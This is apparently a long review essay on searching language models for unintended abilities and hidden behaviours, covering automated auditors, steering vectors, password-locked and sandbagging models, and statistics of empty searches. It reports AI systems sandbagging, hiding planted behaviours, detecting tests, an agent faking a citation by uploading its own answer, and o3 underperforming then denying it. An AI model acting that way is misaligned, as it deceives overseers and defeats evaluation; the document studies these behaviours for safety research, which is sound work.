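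The object is 4 + 3 = 7 units tall in the front view but 5 in the side view, so no object fits both. Even if "square base" refers only to the underside, the side view still has a rectangle below the triangle, and a pyramid seen from the side is just a triangle. The answer also contradicts itself by making the pyramid both 3 and 5 units high. GPT-4o wrote this impossible problem and the wrong answer, the automatic scoring accepted it, and the researchers then picked it as a highlight.

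GPT-4o also correctly solved a logic puzzle about the residents of five houses. The paper describes it as a new 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle that the researchers could not find online. However, the puzzle printed in the appendix has the 15 clues of the famous zebra puzzle, which has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have learned the answer from its training text.

The clearest failure is in arithmetic. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4.

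A second reported failure is debatable. The task was to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o left "Dog" in place, but the second step had already capitalised the word, so a program following the instructions literally would also have left it unchanged.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as explorer, the problem is that two printed answers don't match their tasks. One task asks for a sentence in Lojban, but its answer is about Ithkuil, another constructed language. The other task is about an imaginary species called Resonants, but its answer describes Chromavores. Every task has two versions, so the paper may have paired the question from one version with the answer to the other.

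The same mix-up would explain a supposed failure in which GPT-4o had to build a cipher from ten colour words. The printed answer uses ten animals but encodes the message without error using that key, so it would be correct for a version of the task that asked for animals. Even the arithmetic failure is therefore worth rerunning before anyone relies on it.

### Is this a goal exploration process?

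An IMGEP starts by picking an outcome, whereas the explorer in Automated Capability Discovery starts by picking a question. If the subject fails, the explorer may revise the task, but it doesn't search for another prompt that would produce the desired outcome.

The method is closer to novelty search, with a language model writing the variations, but the novelty is mostly in the interventions. Each embedding represents the task's name, description, estimated difficulty, an example question, the capability it should test and whether the subject succeeded, and only the last of these is an outcome. As in Lenia, varied interventions don't guarantee varied outcomes, so 1,330 different questions don't establish that GPT-4o has or lacks 1,330 different abilities.

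A closer translation would start with a target such as "a correct proof in the form of a limerick". The explorer would find the stored prompt whose answer came closest to the target and have a model rewrite it, repeating this until an answer met the target or the budget ran out. To reuse failed attempts, it would need a way to score any stored answer against any new goal. A language model could do the scoring, but its errors would then affect both the final scores and where the search went next.

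The missing inner search matters most when the subject fails. A recorded failure shows that one prompt did not work often enough, and a different prompt might still succeed. A model can also be recorded as capable by chance. If it solves a task 40% of the time, it has a 32% chance of succeeding in at least three of five independent attempts, which is enough to enter the archive as capable.

A later method changes the models too. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes AC/DC, a program that merges language models and adds noise to their weights while a large model writes increasingly novel and complex tasks for them. AC/DC filters out models that produce gibberish and tasks that seem impossible, and it keeps models with varied skills. Because the weights change, a success by one of these models doesn't show that its predecessors already had the ability.

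### Automated auditors

Automated auditors explore a model's behaviour more than its skills. Petri (2025) is a tool that turns a short written instruction into a multi-turn conversation with the target model. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this kind of tool on models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours, so the correct answer is known. An investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to identify the behaviour in 16 runs for each combination of target and tool set.

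In one condition, the researchers ran Petri on each target with 106 different instructions and gave the investigator access to the 50 conversations with the highest combined scores for "concerning" and "bizarre". Other tools sample text from the target in unusual formats. For example, they may have the target write the user's side of the conversation, which might contain something the target learned to hide in its own replies.

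Auditors of this kind don't invent their own goals, because their search starts from instructions they receive. The "concerning" score is an external reward, since somebody has decided what counts as concerning. The "bizarre" score seems closer to novelty, but the judge rates a single conversation without comparing it with everything in the history. Quality-diversity search has a similar role in safety testing. Samvelyan (2024) used it in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* to build varied collections of prompts that elicit undesirable outputs.

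An auditor's results can also depend on the material it is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave a Petri auditor either a codebase or transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. In some cases the auditor elicited less of the behaviour it was testing for when it had the codebase, and the transcripts did not convincingly help. A low count may therefore reflect the material given to the auditor more than the target model's behaviour.

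Another approach is to train a model to report on itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. In tests on a behaviour that the original model already had, the add-on reported it at rates of only 8% and 10%. An ability left over from a model's original training would be similarly hard to report, so this method cannot yet replace searching for abilities from outside the model.

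### Searching the activations

A search can bypass prompts and look for changes inside the network that alter what it does. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a forum post from 2024, proposed a way to do this without examples of the behaviour. In the simplest version, the program adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at an early layer of the network. If h(v) stands for the activations at a later layer after adding the vector v, the search looks for the v of fixed length that maximises

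‖h(v) − h(0)‖.

The method searches for the vector that causes the largest change later in the model. The post reports that a single prompt was enough to find vectors that overrode a model's safety training, set off planted behaviours and brought out latent capabilities. Random vectors of the same length usually did little more than rephrase the output.

This objective is an intrinsic reward because it measures any change, regardless of its content. But the search has no target outcome. It may also create internal states that no prompt can produce. The search of gene networks had a similar problem when starting levels were far above those in a normal run. A researcher who finds an interesting behaviour this way should therefore look for an ordinary prompt that also produces it.

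Many different steering vectors can also produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a later post that builds on this method, reports over 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each make a model write code. Suppose the model writes code whenever its activations move far enough in one particular direction. For 800 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the squared components in that direction add up to at most the squared length of one vector, so the typical component is at most 1/√800, or 3.5%, of a vector's length. Either a push that small is enough to make the model write code, or many directions have the same effect. An explorer should therefore compare the resulting texts, because counting distinct vectors would count this one behaviour more than 800 times.

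Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, start from the variation already present in a model's answers. Their program generates 30 answers to the same prompt, averages the activations for each answer, and finds the two directions in which these averages differ most. It then steers the model both ways along each direction, and another language model names the contrast, such as formal versus informal.

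To check the results, people listed the stylistic controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. On the best of the four models, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched a request. The same analysis of embeddings of the answers gave 38.4%, so the activations contained useful information that the analysis could not get from the embeddings. But on DeepSeek-7B-Chat the figure was 35.3%, because the main directions reflected the structure of the text more than its style. The method finds styles rather than abilities, and it would probably miss a behaviour that never appears in 30 ordinary answers.

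Representational effective theory comes closer to steering towards a chosen target. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), researchers asked a model to add the numbers from 1 to 11, which it normally did one at a time. When they steered it towards a cluster labelled "known formula retrieval", it switched to a different method. The formula for this sum, n(n + 1)/2, gives 11 × 12/2 = 66. According to the paper, such steering depends on which behaviours are available under the prompt, which suggests that steering selects among existing procedures more than it adds new ones.

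*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, finds that a steering vector's effect varies in size between samples and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours. The thesis's explanation is that a single straight direction in activation space doesn't represent those behaviours well. A striking result on one prompt therefore needs the same follow-up tests as any other candidate competence.

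### How well language models explore

Many of these searches rely on a language model to decide what to try next. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested how well models do this in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, using Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1 was an exception. The weaker models mainly tried combinations they were uncertain about, whereas people also considered empowerment, which here means how useful an element might be for later discoveries.

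In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the players set their own goals. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. After a practice round, players had 144 turns with no assigned goal and then took a surprise test on all the potions.

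The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. They measured the variety of goals by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. A player who always picks the same potion scores 0, and one who divides the turns equally scores ln 6, or about 1.79.

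People explored gradually and differed widely in what they chose. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe they had solved or performed surprisingly poorly. Runs of the same model behaved much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act like the students in the original experiment, helped only a little. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison, but a later test in which GPT-5.4 played the same online game as the human participants led to the same conclusions.

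These results are relevant to Automated Capability Discovery and OMNI, which use language models to decide what is interesting. Molinaro and colleagues point out that researchers have largely assumed, without direct comparison, that models have learned human judgements of interestingness. Their experiment doesn't directly test a novelty filter, since choosing a potion to practise is different from deciding whether a task is new. An explorer doesn't have to resemble a person, but one that keeps returning to a solved goal will explore little.

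Training by reward may make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three environments with no task and up to 100 steps to explore, then measured the share of checkpoints they reached. Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on assigned tasks. Rewarding the model for known tasks had apparently made it explore less, much like the preschoolers who tried fewer actions after a demonstration.

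Agents may also fail to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the agents' task environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts on AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

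Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about unexpected information. Some agents may instead have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. Replacing the solution with an unexpected but legitimate aid, such as a faster tool, would help separate these explanations.

### Is varied sampling a form of curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically". Raising the randomness of the output, generating many answers or searching a tree of possible arguments produces variety, but none of these improves the agent's predictions about its environment. The researchers would call an agent "curious" only if it met four conditions, and they propose a test for each.

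| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how the environment will respond | score its predictions against what happens |
| Its predictions improve through interaction | compare it with an agent that didn't receive the observations |
| It acts where it expects to learn | check that it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and loses this preference when the intrinsic reward is removed |
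| It retains what it learned | clear the conversation but keep the stored memory, then test the predictions again |

Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose for itself what to investigate. By these standards, the simplest IMGEP isn't curious either, because it picks its goals uniformly at random. An IMGEP that picks goals by learning progress comes closer, although people still supply its goal space.

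Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that a language model does learn during a conversation, because its predictions change as the context grows. They accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. But they argue that the conversation eventually exceeds the model's context limit, that the model doesn't choose actions based on where it expects to improve, and that changing the prompting or sampling can't fix either problem.

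That last claim seems too strong when applied to the choice of actions. A model's fixed weights aren't enough to establish it, because a memory-based IMGEP also runs an unchanging program and stores everything it learns in its history. Researchers could prompt a language model to predict the results of several experiments and run the one that would teach it most. The proposed tests could show whether the model did so.

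Existing systems suggest that the conditions can be met. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, WorldLLM meets all four without changing the language model's weights. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each observation and uses an intrinsic reward to choose actions. Prediction error worked best as the reward. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate, which is also a problem for robots with few trials per goal.

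Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that variety broadens a search even without curiosity. Automated Capability Discovery found some real failures this way, including Llama3-8B's inability to rotate a 3 by 3 grid of ones and zeros.

A researcher could use the same system to test whether curiosity would help. The explorer's instructions already suggest that it consider whether the subject will succeed at a proposed task, but the system doesn't score that guess. The researcher could have the explorer state a probability before each task, compare it with the result, and favour the kinds of task on which its predictions were improving. A second explorer with the same budget would propose tasks as before. If the first explorer predicted the subject's results on a fresh set of tasks more accurately than the second, it would have learned more about what the subject can do.

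## Whether such a search would find the unintended abilities of an AI system

Searches of language models have turned up some real surprises. Developers face a harder question, which is whether a search would find a particular ability that they had overlooked. The argument that it would has six premises:

1. The model has abilities that its developers neither aimed at nor tested for.
2. The explorer's interventions can bring these abilities out.
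3. The behaviour descriptor registers them when they appear.
4. Intermediate results lead towards them, or the budget is large enough without that help.
5. Someone can verify a find.
6. The model behaves under exploration as it does elsewhere.

A search can find some unintended abilities if the premises hold for some of them. But a developer who takes a search that finds nothing as a sign that a model can't do something dangerous needs the premises about searching to hold for that ability. Small doubts about each premise can together make a find unlikely. If the model has the ability, and each of the other five premises has an 80% chance of holding for it given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of a confirmed find is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

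### Abilities that nobody aimed at

The best-documented recent case is the ability to write exploits, which are programs that attack software through a flaw in it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models at this. The model could turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack. Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

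This supports only half of the first premise, because Anthropic had tested for the ability. The ability was also not hard to foresee, since repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

Other cases surprised the developers more. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent correctly listed the lakes above a certain size but couldn't supply the web citation the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload.

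The evidence that untested abilities remain is indirect, because any ability that people can name is one they have already noticed. It comes from new search methods, which keep finding more. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models whose weights anyone can download. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. But most of the published highlights are failures of judgement rather than skills, so they are weaker evidence for hidden abilities than for hidden behaviour.

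### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a related idea, emergent abilities, since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump.

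This explains some jumps but probably not all of them. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities could be real. The paper itself reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell to a certain threshold, and this threshold remained under continuous scoring.

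*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, earlier text improved these models' predictions of later text by less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information), and afterward it improved them by about 0.4 nats.

The question is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities "contested", and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score but gradual under a finer one. Descriptions of Mythos Preview differ in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues see a step-change, while the UK's AI Security Institute describes a step up in a field where performance was "already rapidly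 improving".

The first premise doesn't depend on who is right. An ability is emergent if people couldn't have predicted it from smaller models, and unintended if the developers weren't aiming for it. An unintended ability can therefore grow smoothly for years. The dispute matters more for the search, because a finer score may show partial successes that an explorer can build on, where a pass-or-fail score would show only zeros.

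### Planting an ability and searching for it

Researchers can test whether interventions bring out hidden abilities by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and checking whether the interventions reveal it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

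They also defined three terms. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it exhibit the ability, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. The ability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

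In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability during a test. A second team had to identify those two. *AuditBench* planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, along with five well-behaved controls.

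| Experiment | Method of search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | training on good answers, without the password | one example often recovered most of the performance on tasks with long answers; a multiple-choice test took a few hundred |
| Taylor and colleagues | prompts, transcripts and readings of activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | the same, plus training | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
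| *AuditBench* | ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs identified the behaviour |
| *AuditBench* | chat plus the best tool | 58.0% |
| Kane and colleagues | ten kinds of prompt attack | no reliable difference between planted models and controls |
| Kane and colleagues | light training on examples of the behaviour | all five planted models separated from their controls |

Prompting did much worse than training in these experiments. In the first phase of the contest, the searching team worked for 160 hours, missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Once the team could train the models, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still misclassified three of the five.

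Training also makes it hard to tell whether an ability was found or added. A single example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example suggests that the skill was already there. This inference is weaker with hundreds of examples. Kane and colleagues therefore updated only a small share of each model's adjustable numbers, typically 3% to 25%, and compared how well the models picked up the behaviour. Models that already had it in hidden form learned to show it faster than the controls did. If the researchers updated too many numbers, every model learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared.

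Goal exploration has more in common with the best tool in *AuditBench*. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Having the target continue raw text without these varied openings did no better than ordinary chat. The tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Its success rate was 86.6% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

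The searchers also usually knew what kind of thing to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One of the most effective ways to uncover the secret was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. But the auditor, another language model, was told that it was looking for a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, and an explorer looking for unforeseen abilities would have no such hint.

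Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained many of these models to resist questioning. No one trains a model to conceal an ability they have overlooked, so prompts might reveal natural abilities more easily. But Taylor and colleagues warn that training may unlock a password-locked model more easily than one that hides an ability for other reasons.

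### Noticing the ability when it appears

An explorer may miss an ability that a model shows in the middle of a long answer, because no search can detect differences that its descriptor omits. The judges that score language models also make errors. For example, an early judge in the WeirdChat project counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Automated searches often exploit such errors, because wrongly scored answers are usually easier to find than the rare behaviour the scoring should detect.

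Chowdhury and colleagues corrected their scoring rules over several rounds. People labelled transcripts the search had found, and a language model revised the rules wherever the judge disagreed with those labels. This works only for behaviour that somebody can describe in advance, because an ability nobody has thought of has no rules to correct.

*AuditBench* shows that recording the evidence isn't enough either. Some tools produced accurate clues about a planted behaviour, yet the investigating model did no better with them. It sometimes used the tools too little, failed to separate the clues from irrelevant output, or saw the clues and drew no conclusion from them. This premise seems the weakest of the six for unforeseen abilities.

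### Stepping stones and budgets

Suppose an ability appears only if a prompt has three features, each of which occurs independently in one random prompt in 50. All three occur together in one prompt in 125,000, so a random search of 5,000 prompts has about a 4% chance of finding the ability. Now suppose each feature has a visible effect once the earlier ones are in place, and the explorer keeps each feature it finds. It then needs about 50 trials per feature, or 150 in all.

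A nearly correct guess at a password doesn't help a search find the right one, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters. There is no reason for natural abilities to be this well hidden, but nobody has measured for how many of them a nearly correct prompt would help the search.

Partial credit can give a search some stepping stones towards a rare behaviour. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page of profiles for job seekers, describes a method from the AI research lab Transluce that estimates a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers match a description. Transluce trains agents to write prompts that elicit the described behaviour. Even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in a handful of answers, the estimate can guide the search if it rises as prompts get closer to eliciting the behaviour. But somebody has to write the description first, so the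 search follows an external reward.

The budget has to cover repeated answers as well as different prompts. Some behaviours in WeirdChat appear in 1% of a model's answers to the right prompt. An explorer would need about 300 answers to that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing such a behaviour at least once. With five attempts per task, as in the search by Lu and colleagues, the chance is 4.9%, and one success in five would still count as a failure.

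### Verifying a find

False finds can outnumber real ones when the target is rare. Suppose 5 of 5,000 answers show a real ability and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the others. The search would produce about 55 finds, of which 50 are false. A second check with the same error rate would leave about one false find or none, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. Running the same judge again might repeat all 50 mistakes.

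Some abilities are easy to verify. An exploit either breaks into a test machine or doesn't, and a program can check a formal proof. Research ability is much harder to assess. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's account of early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions appeared real but "smaller or differently shaped" than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

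After verifying a find, researchers also need to measure how often the behaviour occurs. Chowdhury and colleagues resampled many answers for each pattern, which separates behaviour that a prompt produces every time from behaviour that it produces once in a hundred tries. To claim that the system has an ability, researchers need to run further trials under changed conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

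OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect rather than behave as it would in daily use. This report is second-hand and gives no rates, but Cywiński and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2025 study, in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional test of dangerous abilities and then denied it.

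Exploration may make the problem worse. Unrealistic data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to an AI system that it is being tested, and an explorer that seeks variety will produce many situations that no ordinary user would.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, some conclusions become less reliable than others. If it writes a working exploit during a test, it can write exploits, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be holding back. Results about a model's tendencies are doubtful either way, because a model that recognises the test might behave better or worse than usual.

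Researchers can partly get around this by reading the model's internal state. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The adapted test gives the model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its activations which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.25 for guessing. It was 0.85 to 0.93 in models that were concealing what they knew, including password-locked ones. However, researchers must already have a list of candidates that includes the right answer, so the method can't discover an ability that no one suspects.

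### What an empty search shows

Suppose an explorer runs 5,000 independent random trials and never sees the ability. If p is the probability that a single trial shows it, the probability of 5,000 misses is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 3/5000 = 0.06%.

If an ability never appears in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 trials, the limit is about 0.06%. An ability with a rate just below that would still appear almost 600 times in a million trials. The calculation assumes that the judge notices every appearance. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.12%.

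The trials must also be independent. If the 5,000 trials are 50 prompts with 100 answers each, the search has sampled only 50 prompts. Even if up to about 6% of all prompts brought out the ability every time, an empty result would still be unsurprising.

People who test software have studied the same problem. In fuzzing, a program bombards other software with automatically generated inputs to expose errors. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecological survey, in which each input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. Species that a survey has seen only once or twice give an idea of how many it has missed. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how to apply the Good–Turing estimator, which the mathematician Alan Turing helped to develop, to a search that has found no errors:

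U ≈ f₁/n,

where U is the probability that the next trial reveals something new, n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. If 100 kinds of outcome have each appeared once in 5,000 trials, the next trial has about a 2% chance of revealing a new kind. The chance that it reveals a particular undiscovered ability can't be higher than this, provided the descriptor would count that ability as new.

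Both calculations assume that every trial draws from the same distribution, but a directed search changes its distribution as it learns. In the one-parameter toy system, the chance of reaching a given upper bin rose from 1% to 5% once the explorer was working from the ramp. A limit based on the early trials would be far too low for the later ones. The limit can also be too high if the explorer keeps returning to one region and hardly samples the rest.

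In Böhme's first tests with a directed fuzzer, the ecological estimators still worked reasonably well. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators designed for undirected search substantially underestimate the remaining risk in directed search. An engineer who relied on them might stop a search that should have run for orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes estimators that allow for the changing probabilities.

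A simpler precaution is to keep some purely random trials and analyse them separately. The basic goal exploration loop already draws about a tenth of its trials at random, so a run of 5,000 includes roughly 500 independent trials. If none of them shows the ability, the limit is about 0.6%. The directed trials may well be better at finding the ability, but they don't tighten this limit.

None of these methods gives any information about interventions that the search could never have drawn. A sample of ordinary English questions will practically never contain a model's password, so the measured rate can be zero even when the locked ability is fully intact. Gemma3-27b-it, one of the models that Kane and colleagues studied, writes as though in distress only after several exchanges, so a search limited to single questions could miss this however long it ran. Such a search could also miss abilities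 that need tools, long projects or other agents.

When a search finds nothing, an independent method can make that result more convincing. The search behind WeirdChat found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues then trained the model lightly on examples of each behaviour, updating 5% of the trainable parameters. For the false claims about code, the model reached 64% of the score it reached when all of those parameters were updated. For the other two behaviours, it reached 0%. The light training thus agreed with the prompt search on all three behaviours, but this was a small comparison in one model, and the researchers knew the earlier results.

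### Benchmarks, expert testers and explorers

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is the clearest measure of the abilities it covers and lets researchers compare models over time, but it can't reveal an ability it doesn't test. Benchmarks also go out of date. Since 2023, the AI Security Institute has had to build progressively harder cyber tests, moving from chat questions to simulated attacks with many steps.

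Even on the listed abilities, a low score may reflect how people ran the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the ability. It cites work by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which better elicitation made a much larger difference on certain tasks than using a newer version of the model.

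Expert testers can follow a hunch and notice things that no list mentions. For example, users of an early version of GPT-4 without chat training reported that it could guess who had written an unsigned draft. These reports are anecdotal, but a standard test would hardly have prompted anyone to look for this ability. But experts lack time. *Section 4a*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card, describes a 24-hour period of testing before Mythos Preview became available in the company's internal tools. About a dozen assessments ran in parallel and missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later.

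Explorers can run far more trials than people, but they depend on automatic judges and on the prompts a language model generates. Different automatic tools also miss different things. In *AuditBench*, giving the investigator transcripts from the auditing tool Petri lowered its overall success from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the transcripts, it identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 under ordinary chat, but it identified a planted concern with animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

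Researchers can therefore combine these methods. An explorer generates candidates, experts decide which are real and correct the judge's errors, and confirmed finds become benchmark questions for later models. If no prompt has produced a suspected behaviour, researchers can then use light training to check for it.

Comparing two independent searches also gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists do this by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose an explorer finds 40 unintended abilities, a team of experts finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The experts found 12 of the explorer's 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all such abilities, the total is about 100. The two lists contain 58 different abilities, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both searches will tend to find the same easy abilities, and because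 it leaves out any ability that neither method could reach.

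## Whether agents that set their own goals acquire abilities nobody intended

Training on self-set goals, unlike searching with prompts, changes a language model's weights, so an agent can gain an ability that no earlier version of it had. The designers choose how the agent generates goals but not the individual goals, and they may not foresee what the agent must learn to reach one.

A goal space limits what a robot aims for, but the robot finds its own means. Suppose a kitchen robot practises moving a cup. Its goal space contains 100 positions, 20 of them inside a closed cupboard, and its behaviour descriptor records only where the cup ends up. Nobody has listed door-opening as a skill, but the robot can't get the cup to those 20 positions without opening the door, so with enough practice it may well learn to.

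The designer can still prevent this in several ways. Removing the 20 positions from the goal space takes away the robot's reason to open the door, and locking the door ensures that practice never succeeds. The selection rule determines how much practice the robot gets. Uniform sampling gives the cupboard a fifth of the goals, while learning progress would give it more once the robot began to succeed. All of these methods depend on the designer noticing that the cupboard matters. The designer might also be pleased that the robot can open doors, despite never having listed that skill.

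### A model that writes its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming exercises that the models wrote themselves. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, so that 4 becomes 9. The model may have to do one of three things:

- work out the output 9 from the program and the input 4 (deduction);
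- find an input that makes the program return 9 (abduction);
- write the program from a short description and examples such as 4 → 9 and 1 → 3, so that it also works on hidden examples (induction).

Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so no person has to. The researchers supplied a single starting exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it. For most new exercises, the prompt contains some of the model's earlier ones and an instruction to write something different.

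The same model acts as proposer and solver. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a "learnability" reward that depends on s, the share of several attempts at the exercise that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

When the model attempts each exercise eight times, an exercise it solves once gets a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times gets 0.5, and one it always or never solves gets 0. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to exercises the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderate difficulty most.

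The formula also measures difficulty rather than improvement. If a program returned the roll of a die, the solver would guess correctly about one time in six, and the exercise would usually earn a high reward although there was nothing to learn. The toy cat that wanders at random presents the same problem. Zhao and colleagues avoid most such cases by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ, though a die would still pass one time in six. They introduced this rule to keep the checking simple and note that it excludes a large class of useful programs.

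The table shows average scores before and after training on benchmarks that the researchers did not use for training.

| Starting model | Maths before | Maths after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
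| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

The maths scores rose more than the code scores in every model, although all the exercises were about code. Some exercises had mathematical content, such as a program that calculates a triangle's area from its sides.

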